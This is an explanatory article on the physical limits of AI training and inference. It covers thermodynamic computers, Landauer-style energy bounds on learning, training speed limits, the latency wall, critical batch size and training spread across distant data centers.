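A thermodynamic computer works at energies close to kT and uses the thermal noise that ordinary chips suppress. Its basic units are small circuits whose voltages fluctuate constantly. Adjustable connections between the units give each combination of voltages x an energy V(x). The circuit's forces push it toward low energy while noise knocks it about at random. If it runs long enough to settle, the chance of finding it at x is proportional to

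exp(−V(x)/kT)

Reading the voltages then gives a random sample from this distribution. An engineer programs the machine by choosing connections that produce the desired distribution. For example, a single unit with energy ½ax² produces a bell curve with variance kT/a. Generative AI involves a lot of sampling, which digital chips have to do by computing the probabilities and then generating random numbers.

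The start-up Extropic proposed a chip of this type in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025). An energy function complicated enough to describe images has many deep valleys, and a noisy circuit can get stuck in one for a long time. Extropic's design therefore builds an image through a chain of simpler sampling steps, each of which removes some noise from the previous result. The company measured a transistor circuit that generates random bits. It had not built the full system, but it simulated it and estimated that it would match a GPU on a simple image benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

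In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, Whitelam (2026) simulated a machine that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 784 pixels. The model had 74 units, ten of them outputs, and about 61,000 adjustable parameters, most of which connected pixels to units. At the start of each run, the program switched on the connections and the image together. After a fixed time, about 0.2 microseconds for a device made of electrical circuits, it read the ten outputs and took the highest as the answer.

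The simulated computer was right on 97.25 percent of the images, about as good as a simple neural network. Without noise it would have scored 97.70 percent, so noise lowered accuracy only slightly, but it made the answers for about 13 percent of the images vary from run to run. Accuracy was highest at the planned reading time, before the units had settled, so this machine computes with the path toward equilibrium rather than by sampling from the equilibrium itself.

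Whitelam then compared its waste with a thermodynamic minimum. Moving a noisy system from one probability distribution to another in a time τ must produce entropy of at least

W²/(μkTτ)

in units of k. Here W measures how far the probabilities have to move, and μ measures how readily the units respond to a force. Switching everything on abruptly wasted a lot of energy. When the program turned the connections on gradually, the machine took more than twice as long but kept its accuracy, and its efficiency rose to at least 61 percent of the maximum. This is the sense in which it came within 40 percent of the thermodynamic limit.

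That limit applies only to one particular change of distribution, made in a particular time. Another machine might recognize the digit with a smaller change, so the limit is not the minimum energy for the task. The calculation also leaves out the electronics that would store the 61,000 parameters, load the image and read the outputs. In a real device, these could easily use more energy than the noisy units.

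### Learning in memory

Training writes parameters as well as using them. In an ordinary memory cell, a fixed energy barrier protects the contents, and each write uses roughly as much energy as the barrier. *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (Chen, Leugering and colleagues, 2024) gives typical barriers of 10^-14 to 10^-12 joules, millions of times Landauer's limit.

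Learning-in-memory changes the energy barrier that holds stored parameters in place during training. The barrier starts low because early values don't need to last. Thermal noise moves the parameters around, while a small force derived from the training error biases them toward values that reduce it. As training converges, the barrier rises and fixes the values. Researchers have built small arrays of cells that become harder to change in this way, but the energy figures for large models are theoretical.

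Chen and colleagues project that training a model with 10^15 parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a brain, would take 10^8 to 10^9 joules, or 28 to 280 kilowatt-hours. They estimate that conventional hardware would take about 10^16 joules. The projection is close to Landauer's limit for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, which is 80 kilowatt-hours for the 10^28 FLOP they assume. It is best read as a lower bound for this approach, not a forecast of a device's energy use.

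The assumed training compute is also very low for a model of that size. By the 6ND rule, 10^28 FLOP is enough to train a model with 10^15 parameters on only 1.7 × 10^12 tokens, about one token for every 600 parameters. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Matching that ratio would take 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, and if energy rose in proportion, the projected energy use would be 0.3 to 3 gigawatt-hours.

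### From test devices to a training run

Llama 3.1 405B has about 7 million times as many parameters as Whitelam's simulated computer. Vaire has demonstrated an adder, but a training chip also needs multipliers, memory and links to other chips. Even if every part of every AI chip used 29 percent less power, a data center would use only about 12 percent less, because those chips receive about 40 percent of its power.

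Running reversible chips more slowly saves more energy, but more chips are then needed to do the same work. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) presents AI as the most promising use for reversible computing because its work can easily be split among many processors. An ideal adiabatic chip running at a tenth of its normal speed uses a tenth of the energy per operation, so ten of them could replace one ordinary chip and use 90 percent less energy.

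If adiabatic chips cost as much as an H100 did in 2023 ($30,000, plus $3,000 for five years of electricity), a buyer who replaced one full-speed chip with ten running at a tenth of the speed would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity. In general, if a chip costs P and its electricity at full speed costs E, then n chips at 1/n of the speed cost nP + E/n, which is lowest when n = √(E/P). Ten slow chips would be the best choice only if the electricity for one full-speed chip cost 100 times as much as the chip.

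The trade is more attractive to a developer who cannot get more power. A chip at a tenth of the speed draws a hundredth of the power, so 100 of them could do the work of ten H100s on the 700 watts that one H100 uses. They would cost $2.7 million more than the ten H100s and save 6.3 kilowatts, which is about $430 per watt saved, over a hundred times the cost per watt of building a gas power station.

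## The least energy that learning itself requires

Landauer's limit applies to any program that erases information, whether or not the program learns. Learning might also have its own minimum energy requirement. A learner's memory starts out unrelated to what it is learning about and ends up correlated with it, and the second law of thermodynamics restricts how a physical system can build up such a correlation.

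### A neuron that learns from a teacher

In *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, Goldt and Seifert (2017) derived a minimum for the energy that a single artificial neuron, the student, needs to learn. The student receives N inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. A second neuron, the teacher, has the same design but fixed random weights. The student trains on inputs labeled with the teacher's outputs and must adjust its weights until it gives the same outputs as the teacher for new inputs.

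The student's weights are physical quantities in contact with surroundings at temperature T. A spring pulls each weight toward zero, thermal noise jostles it, and each labeled example pushes it in the direction that makes the teacher's answer more likely. In units of k, the entropy that a weight produces is

ΔS + Q/(kT)

where Q is the heat it releases and ΔS is the change in its own entropy, which measures how widely its possible values are spread.

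The other quantity in the bound is the information that the student's answers carry about the teacher's:

I = ln 2 − S(ε), with S(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

Here ε is the share of new inputs that the student gets wrong. A student who guesses has ε = 1/2 and I = 0. A perfect student has I = ln 2, which is one bit. A student who is wrong 10 percent of the time has I = 0.37, or about half a bit. Goldt and Seifert proved, for a single weight and for very large networks, that the entropy produced per weight is at least I. A network with a million weights and a 10 percent error rate must therefore have produced at least 370,000 k of entropy.

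The proof begins by applying the second law to one weight. The weight's gain in entropy plus the heat it releases must be at least the information it gains about the rest of the system. Adding this up over all the weights and over time shows that the total entropy produced is at least the information that the student's weights together hold about the teacher's. Because the teacher's weights are independent, this information is at least N times the information that one student weight holds about the matching teacher weight. Finally, a calculation cannot add information to its inputs, so the student's answers can't contain more information about the teacher's answers than the student's weights contain about the teacher's weights.

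Dividing the information by the entropy gives an efficiency of at most 1. A student with a single weight can approach this maximum if the push from the examples builds up very slowly to a high strength. Under the simplest learning rule, which moves the weight after every example, the heat grows with the square of the push's strength if the push starts suddenly. A rule that moves the weight only when the student's answer is wrong wastes less energy when the push is strong.

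In the slow limit, the student learns a bit without releasing any heat. All the entropy goes into the weight, which started near zero and is now equally likely to be far to the left or far to the right, depending on the teacher. Resetting the weight later to learn a new rule, without using information from the teacher, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is Landauer's limit.

Large networks are less efficient because each label depends on all the inputs and so provides little information about any one weight. The fluctuating pushes on the weights also keep them releasing heat long after the student has stopped improving. Goldt and Seifert therefore derived a sharper bound that leaves out the heat needed just to maintain this steady state. By that measure, the best efficiency was about 0.2 for all three learning rules they studied, or about 0.5 when they counted the information in the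 weights instead of the answers. These figures overstate the overall efficiency, since in their model the omitted heat per weight grows without limit as the network gets larger.

Speed also lowers efficiency. In *Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved for a broad class of systems that a learner in a steady state has an efficiency below 1 whenever it releases heat. In one of their examples, a living cell tracks the concentration of a chemical around it. It was most efficient when the concentration changed so rarely that the cell learned almost nothing per second.

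### Networks made of springs

*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) analyzes the energy a modern, many-layered network would need if it were a physical system rather than a program on a chip. Tkachenko's earlier estimate for running a network allowed for up to one erased bit per neuron, but the latest version of the analysis removes that allowance.

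In Tkachenko's model, the value of each neuron is the position of a physical object. A spring pulls the object toward the value that an ordinary network would calculate from the layer before. The total energy is

E = (κ/2) Σ |x_n − f_n(W_n x_(n−1) + b_n)|²

where x_n holds the positions in layer n, W_n and b_n are the parameters, f_n is the rule by which neurons respond, κ is the stiffness of the springs, and the sum runs over the layers. Whatever the input and the parameters, exactly one arrangement leaves every spring relaxed, and that arrangement is the ordinary network's answer.

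To run the network, an operator fixes the input positions and lets the others settle. If the input then changes slowly, the rest of the network follows. The free energy, which determines how much work a slow change requires, is the same for every input, so the total work is zero. Landauer's limit does not apply because it comes from erasing memory. A memory needs at least two long-lived states, and this network has only one for each input.

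Any real device runs at a finite speed, so drag turns some of the work into heat. Tkachenko puts the minimum heat at about kT per neuron in the widest layer when the network runs as fast as it can while still settling. For a language model with 65 billion parameters and a widest layer of about a million dimensions, that is around 10^-14 joules per token. Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic at Landauer's limit would take 10^-8 joules per token, and current hardware takes about one joule.

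During training, the operator fixes the correct output as well as the input. The current parameters usually can't satisfy both, so the springs stretch, and the energy stored in them is the loss. If the parameters are free to move, the springs pull them in the direction that reduces the loss. The balance of forces inside the network gives the same equations as the backward pass in ordinary training.

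Thermal noise moves the parameters too, giving each about ½kT of random energy. What the network has learned stands out from this noise only if training lowers the average energy by at least about kT per parameter. That energy becomes heat, even if training is very slow. For N parameters, the minimum is roughly

Γ × (1 + R) × N × kT

where Γ is the drop in average energy per parameter in units of kT, and must be at least about 1. R measures how much the pulls from different examples disagree, since parameters that move back and forth waste energy. The threshold for Γ is an order-of-magnitude argument and not a theorem. Tkachenko's figures for large models also leave out R, which could be large because single examples often pull in very different directions.

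He tested the theory by simulating a network with 1,510 parameters that classified small images of handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the work needed to run the trained network came within 4 percent of the theoretical minimum. When the energy released fell below the thermal noise, accuracy dropped to chance. In training, the heat released by the moving parameters was proportional to the predicted amount, but about three times as large. The network learned nothing when the drop in energy was below about kT per parameter, as the theory predicted.

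The threshold is the energy needed to learn anything at all, and good performance took far more. By the curve Tkachenko fitted to his results, getting within one percentage point of the best accuracy, about 91 percent, took around 56,000 kT per parameter.

*Learning with springs and sticks* (2025) describes a similar threshold in another mechanical learner, which could not learn from a dataset unless its free energy changed by at least a certain amount.

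Tkachenko's bound covers finding the parameters but not keeping them, which would take some kind of latch. His model also lacks attention, the operation that language models use to relate each token to earlier ones. Each new spring network would also need its own training, whereas copying a trained digital model takes almost no energy.

### A speed limit for training

The minimum work needed to run a spring network at finite speed comes from an inequality that relates the distance a system moves, the time it takes and the entropy it produces. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues, 2023) solves the same inequality for time and applies it to the training of ordinary networks.

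The simplest case is training by very small steps, without noise. The weights always move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, at a speed v equal to the steepness of the loss, so the loss falls at a rate of v². For a given distance and time, the total of v² over the run is smallest when the weights move in a straight line at constant speed. This gives

T ≥ d²/ΔL

where T is the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate), d is the straight-line distance between the initial and final weights, and ΔL is the drop in loss. If the weights move a distance of 10 and the loss falls by 2, T must be at least 50. With a learning rate of 0.001, that means at least 50,000 steps.

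This result bounds training as an abstract process and does not limit the electricity used. The "entropy production" in the formula is the drop in loss, which has no units of energy, so the same run would have the same speed limit on a chip that used a thousand times as much power.

Seroussi and colleagues tested the bound on small image-recognition networks trained on 500 to 5,000 pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Much of the drop in loss came at the very start, when the weights had moved little, and brought no matching gain in accuracy. After that, training stayed within a roughly constant factor of the limit, and the weights followed a nearly straight path. These networks reached only 30 to 47 percent accuracy, so the result may not carry over to large models.

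Training may still be much slower than it could be, because the bound applies only to routes between the same two sets of weights. A better method might find equally good weights closer to the starting point. The scale of the loss is also arbitrary. Doubling the loss doubles the speed of the weights and halves the minimum time, until the steps become too large for the theory to apply.

### The minimum for a trillion parameters

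Calculating the thermodynamic bound in joules for a large model requires an estimate of how much information its parameters hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. They then calculated how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the strings. As they added more strings, the saving grew and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised this limit only from 3.5 to 3.8.

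Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to a different family of models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on artificial facts. The exact figure matters little here because a 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits.

For 10^12 parameters, the minimum energy at room temperature is

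10^12 × 3.6 bits × 2.9 × 10^-21 J per bit ≈ 10^-8 J

The minimum energy that learning requires is about 10^-8 joules, which an H100 uses in about a fortieth of a clock cycle. A training run of 10^27 FLOP at a site like Colossus 2 would use about 8 × 10^14 joules, or 8 × 10^22 times the minimum.

The hardware's distance from Landauer's limit accounts for a factor of about 25 million of this gap, and the remaining factor of 3 × 10^15 comes from the way models are trained. By the 6ND rule, the run processes 1.7 × 10^14 tokens and performs 10^15 FLOP for each parameter. At 10 bits per FLOP, it erases about 10^16 bits for each parameter, which ends up storing 3.6 bits.

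The bound depends only on the information that ends up in the weights and does not include the search for good ones, so it doesn't show that training could become 8 × 10^22 times more efficient. Copying a finished model to another machine puts the same amount of information into the new weights, so copying a model has the same minimum as training it. Similarly, storing a 256-bit cipher key takes only 7 × 10^-19 joules at Landauer's limit, however hard the key is to find.

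Thermodynamics does not set a minimum energy for the search either, since a reversible computer could in principle carry it out. The number of operations the search needs is what matters, and nobody has proved a useful lower limit on that number for language models.

A somewhat higher minimum comes from counting the data. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, considered a computer that fits a straight line through the origin to n data points, keeps the slope and erases the points. The least energy is

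kT ln 2 × (n × H_point − H_slope)

where H_point and H_slope are the bits of information in one point and in the slope. With a million points of 30 bits each, the computer erases 30 million bits to keep a few dozen. Less noisy data lowers the minimum, because the two coordinates of a point then predict each other and contain less information between them.

The same reasoning applies to text. At about 3 bits per token, roughly Chinchilla's loss, erasing each of the 1.7 × 10^14 training tokens once would release about 10^-6 joules. This is not a strict minimum, because a developer usually keeps the original data, and a machine that still has the original can clear its working copy reversibly.

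| What the figure covers, for 10^12 parameters and 10^27 FLOP | Energy |
|---|---|
| Tkachenko's threshold, kT per parameter | 4 × 10^-9 J |
| Storing 3.6 bits per parameter | 10^-8 J |
| Erasing each training token once | 10^-6 J |
| 56,000 kT per parameter, as in Tkachenko's simulation | 2 × 10^-4 J |
| Ordinary 8-bit arithmetic at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^7 J |
| Electricity at a site like Colossus 2 | 8 × 10^14 J |

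The estimate in the fourth row is extrapolated from one tiny network and could be far off. Even if the true value were a billion times higher, it would still be below Landauer's limit for the arithmetic, so a developer using ordinary digital chips would reach Landauer's limit first.

### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose comparing learners by how much they learn per joule. Suppose a robot enters a maze whose layout it doesn't know. Its gain is how much more information about the layout its memory holds after exploring than before. Dividing this gain by the energy used gives a score in bits per joule. A companion score measures control, using the number of bits that the robot's actions can convey to its later sensor readings. This number shows how many distinguishable outcomes the robot can bring about.

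The proposal builds on Goldt and Seifert's work to derive a ceiling on learning of 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. A quantum computer could not exceed this ceiling either, because preparing and measuring its qubits also uses energy. If every bit stored in the trillion-parameter model counted as a gain, its training run would achieve about 0.004 bits per joule.

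The ceiling holds only if the learner reuses a limited memory or the calculation includes the energy needed to prepare blank memory. A reversible circuit can copy any number of bits into blank memory while releasing almost no heat, so a learner with a free supply of blank memory could have an unlimited score. The student with a single weight avoided releasing heat in much the same way, by postponing the reset.

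For ordinary text, no one can write down the hidden structure that a model is supposed to learn. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest instead measuring how many fewer bits the model needs than a simpler model to compress a fixed test set. Doubling the length of the test set doubles this score, and choosing a worse simple model also raises it. They therefore describe the scores as relative to a benchmark, not universal.

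If the reducible loss falls as the 1/6 power of compute, then after a tenfold increase in compute, each further joule saves about one-fifteenth as many bits as before. These diminishing returns come from the scaling law and would be the same for a computer at Landauer's limit.

The score also counts all bits of structure equally, although some are much more useful than others. *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2024) studied theoretical engines that extract work from patterns in data. It found that an engine with too much memory can fit chance patterns in its training data and then waste energy on new data.

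## The speed of light and the largest possible training run

Part of the work in training has to happen in a fixed order, and each step includes a delay while numbers travel between chips. A developer with enough money can buy more chips and electricity, but extra chips do not remove these delays. The resulting limit is called the latency wall.

### What has to happen in order

Each layer of a language model works on the output of the one before it, so a token passes through the layers one at a time, and the backward pass goes through them again in reverse. Updates also have to happen one after another.

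Many chips can work at once within one layer and one batch. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways of dividing the work, which differ in how often the chips must exchange results.

| Method | What each chip gets | When chips exchange results |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a share of the batch | once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | some of the layers | when a token moves on to another chip's layers |
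| Tensor parallelism | a slice of each layer's parameters | after every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | some of each layer's experts | in every layer |

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

Large runs combine several ways of dividing the work, because each creates more traffic between chips as it divides the work more finely. For Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, the developers split the batch 64 ways, the stack of layers 8 ways and each layer 8 ways, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. They also had to keep the chips with later layers from sitting idle while the earlier layers ran. The usual solution is to cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the layers, as on an assembly line.

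### Deriving the latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a training run could get with unlimited chips. In their simplified model, each layer performs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass, and each multiplication ends with an exchange of data between chips. The backward pass requires twice as much arithmetic, but half of it computes the parameter changes, which no other layer has to wait for. The backward pass therefore also adds only two multiplications per layer that must run in sequence. If there are L layers and each multiplication with its exchange takes at least time t, an update takes at least 4Lt.

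The number of updates is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size B. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs 20N/B updates, and they all have to fit into the training time T:

(20N/B) × 4Lt ≤ T, and so N ≤ (B/L) × T/(80t)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and a run of three months, or 7.9 × 10^6 seconds:

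N ≤ (4 × 10^6 / 100) × (7.9 × 10^6 s) / (80 × 9 × 10^-6 s) ≈ 4.4 × 10^14

This model would have about a thousand times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. It would train on 8.8 × 10^15 tokens in 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds each. The run would take 2 × 10^31 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

Training compute grows with the square of N, so halving the delay or doubling the batch would quadruple the limit. For the same reason, errors in the assumptions have a large effect, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the result only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

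Extending the run from three months to nine would also raise the limit ninefold, to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that instead of training for longer than about nine months, a developer would do better to start later, with better chips and algorithms.

At the limit, most chips would be idle most of the time. Keeping them all busy requires splitting the batch into about 2L pieces. If each chip works on one layer, it performs six multiplications on each piece, or 12L in sequence instead of 4L. Each update then takes three times as long, and the limit falls ninefold, to 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

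Epoch AI separately estimated the largest possible training run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Assuming batches of 60 million tokens, a delay of 120 microseconds per layer and a nine-month run, one of its calculations gave 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The batch is 15 times as large as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's, but the implied model is also much deeper, at about 840 layers, so the two results are close.

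The wall limits the number of updates, and therefore tokens, more directly than it limits FLOP. A developer with more chips could still make the layers wider, which adds parameters but no steps, but this would lower the loss only slightly. Under the refitted scaling law, the reducible loss at the wall would be about 0.007, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. Even an infinitely wide model trained on the same 8.8 × 10^15 tokens would have a reducible loss of 0.003.

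### Critical batch size

The easiest way to reduce the number of updates is to process more tokens in each one. The direction of an update is an average over the tokens in the batch, so a larger batch makes it more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, further tokens add little.

In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this:

progress per update = (largest possible progress) / (1 + B_c/B)

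B_c is the critical batch size. An update makes 9 percent of the largest possible progress with a batch a tenth of that size, 50 percent with a batch of exactly that size, and 91 percent with a batch ten times as large. Increasing the batch size from B_c to ten times B_c therefore cuts the number of updates by a factor of only 1.8, while the run processes 5.5 times as many tokens.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because a good model's remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that it is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, which would make it grow as the 1/6 power of compute. Depth also grew in the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, with the number of layers rising as the 0.27 power of parameter count, or about the 0.135 power of compute. The two trends nearly cancel in the ratio B/L, so the calculation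 above kept it fixed. A real run near the limit would probably use tens of millions of tokens per batch and hundreds of layers.

If the batch can grow much faster than the depth, the wall moves a long way. Let a be the batch's exponent minus the depth's, and suppose that 4 million tokens and 100 layers are right for a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The limit then becomes

(3 × 10^23) × [(2 × 10^31)/(3 × 10^23)]^(1/(1 − 2a)) FLOP

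| How the batch size grows | a | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|
| in step with depth | 0 | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| inversely to reducible loss | 0.03 | 7 × 10^31 FLOP |
| as the 0.47 power of training tokens | 0.10 | 2 × 10^33 FLOP |
| as the square root of training tokens | 0.115 | 4 × 10^33 FLOP |
| as the 0.33 power of compute | 0.2 | 3 × 10^36 FLOP |

The last row is Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's optimistic case. They point out that a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so delay would no longer matter. The Chinese developer DeepSeek fitted the exponent of 0.33 to the optimal batch size, not the critical one. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) defines the optimal size by the model's final performance and the critical size by the trade-off between speed and efficiency. Using DeepSeek's fit here also means extending it 13 orders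 of magnitude beyond the reference run.

The two rows based on training tokens have better support. Zhang and colleagues published the 0.47 power in 2024, and Bergsma and colleagues found roughly a square root in 2025. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a scaling law in which the number of updates needed at a given batch size depends mostly on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size.

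Batches used in practice have also exceeded the lower estimates. DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, used batches of up to 63 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of 27 million for that much data, and so does the rule in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation. Bergsma and colleagues' result, scaled down from a larger dataset, gives about 95 million. DeepSeek may have accepted some waste to finish sooner, so its choice doesn't show which formula is right.

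A controlled test on a small model also suggests that the critical batch size is larger than Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million. The best achievable loss varied by only 0.004, so even the largest batch was below the critical size. The formula gives a critical size of 0.9 million. The test used a newer training method, which may explain the difference.

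Depth has changed less. The pattern in Hoffmann and colleagues' models predicts 120 layers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but only 61 layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the pattern predicts 63 layers for a model of that size.

Shallower models might work nearly as well. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. It is much less clear whether developers could train models without those layers from the start.

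Mixture-of-experts models are at a disadvantage because they perform fewer FLOP per token for the same number of parameters, so a fixed number of updates amounts to less training compute. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a model that uses one expert in 16 has a limit 16 times lower at the same batch size. A batch four times as large would make up the difference.

### The bandwidth limit

Chips start to wait for data long before delays make a run impossible. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about d^3 multiplications but moves only about 3d^2 numbers. Halving the width of the matrices each chip handles therefore cuts its multiplications to an eighth, but cuts the numbers it moves only to a quarter. If the matrices are small enough, moving the numbers takes longer than multiplying them.

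For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, memory keeps up with the arithmetic circuits if the pieces are at least 900 numbers wide. Connections between servers are much slower, so by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a server with eight H100s needs pieces about 26,000 numbers wide to avoid waiting for the network.

One simulation searches for the best way to divide each training run across chips. In simulated three-month runs on H100s, efficiency fell below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain once the run reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. On the older A100, this drop came later, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because Nvidia sped up arithmetic more than memory and networks between the two chips.

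Beyond this point, each extra chip helps less than the last. If efficiency falls as the fourth root of the number of chips, 16 times as many chips do 8 times as much work. Once delay becomes the bottleneck, extra chips don't help at all.

The simulation also covered improved versions of the H100 cluster:

| Cluster | Efficient up to |
|---|---|
| H100s with standard connections | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
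| with a tenth of the delay | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| with the fast links used inside a server connecting every chip | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| with both improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |

Either improvement alone raises the limit by at most a factor of 20, while the two together raise it 2,500-fold.

Nvidia has since improved the links, and its GB200 racks connect 72 chips the way earlier servers connected eight. A rack can do about 1.8 × 10^17 16-bit FLOP per second, with 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 28.8 terabits per second of network bandwidth. For such racks, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten times the limit for H100 servers. The limit rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth, so doubling the speed of the rack's outside connections would raise it another 16-fold, to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Delay also starts to reduce efficiency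 at about that scale.

In 2024 Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

### How much of the delay is light

About half of the 9 microseconds is time spent starting and finishing an operation, which doesn't depend on distance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured how long an A100 takes to multiply very small matrices and found that it never took less than about 4.5 microseconds. The rest is an allowance for exchanging results over a fast network.

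Light in an optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or one kilometer in 5 microseconds. The table uses this speed for every distance. The last column shows the latency limit if each multiplication had to wait only for a signal to cover that distance.

| Distance | Signal time | Compared with 9 microseconds | Latency limit from light alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a chip, 3 cm | 0.15 nanoseconds | 1/60,000 | 8 × 10^40 FLOP |
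| a rack, 2 m | 10 nanoseconds | 1/900 | 2 × 10^37 FLOP |
| a campus, 1 km | 5 microseconds | 1/2 | 7 × 10^31 FLOP |
| a continental network, 4,800 km | 24 milliseconds | 2,700 times | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The first two limits are only upper bounds, because a model that large would not fit on a chip or in a rack. The last limit is less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The placement of the chips therefore matters a great deal, but only for the messages they exchange in every layer.

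Most of those messages can stay local. In data parallelism, chips all over the cluster have to combine their results, but only once per update. In pipeline parallelism, a chip sends its output to the chips that hold the next layers, and those chips can be nearby. Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent exchanges, but only between chips that share a layer and work on the same piece of the batch.

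Epoch AI considered a group of 2,000 chips sharing layers in this way. At 72 chips to a rack, they would fill 28 racks, which could stand within 30 meters of one another. Light would cross that distance in 0.15 microseconds. Epoch AI estimated that each exchange on a standard 2024 network would take 50 microseconds, over 300 times as long, even though a single exchange involves only about 45 of the chips. Most of that time is spent passing the message through a series of servers and switches. Connecting the servers directly would avoid many of these stages but require far more cabling. Better software also reduces the delay, and Meta says that its modified communication software for Llama 3.1 saved tens of microseconds.

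If engineers removed every delay except light's travel time, the 400 exchanges within a 30-meter group would take 60 microseconds per update for a model with 100 layers. Collecting the results from a one-kilometer campus and sending back the new parameters would add 10 microseconds. An update would then take 70 microseconds instead of 3,600, which would raise the limit to about 6 × 10^34 FLOP. This estimate is generous, since the arithmetic would also take time and a larger model would need larger groups.

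The published wall at 2 × 10^31 FLOP is therefore mostly a technological limit. The speed of light also sets a fundamental limit, but for a well-arranged cluster it is thousands of times higher, and engineers may not get close to it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that technology like today's could cut the delay by about tenfold at best, to 0.9 microseconds, because reading a number from a chip's main memory already takes a sizable fraction of that time. A tenfold cut would raise the wall a hundredfold, to 2 × 10^33 FLOP.

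### Training across distant sites

Because data parallelism needs only one exchange per update, developers can use it to spread a run over distant sites. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber connecting major data centers in the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around it, and a standard exchange takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each, it could reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP, about the same as Epoch AI's limit for delays inside a data center, where each update needs thousands of faster exchanges.

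Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out a more detailed design. It places data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The data centers would together draw 10 gigawatts and complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, of which it would use 4 trillion for each token, and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

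Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues' results, Epoch AI assumed batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million updates of 4.8 seconds each. After each update, the sites would take about 220 milliseconds to exchange results. Light's travel time accounts for only 24 milliseconds of this. The rest is spent sending the data through connections that carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if training paused during the exchanges, the run would take only 5 percent longer.

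The network would cost $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and the computing equipment.

The design depends on the very large batch. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size of 63 million tokens, the run would need 32 million updates and have only 0.27 seconds for each. The exchanges would then lengthen training by as much as 80 percent unless the sites kept working during them.

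Companies have tried this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses when they can get enough power, because a distributed network has more parts that can fail and needs permits in many places.

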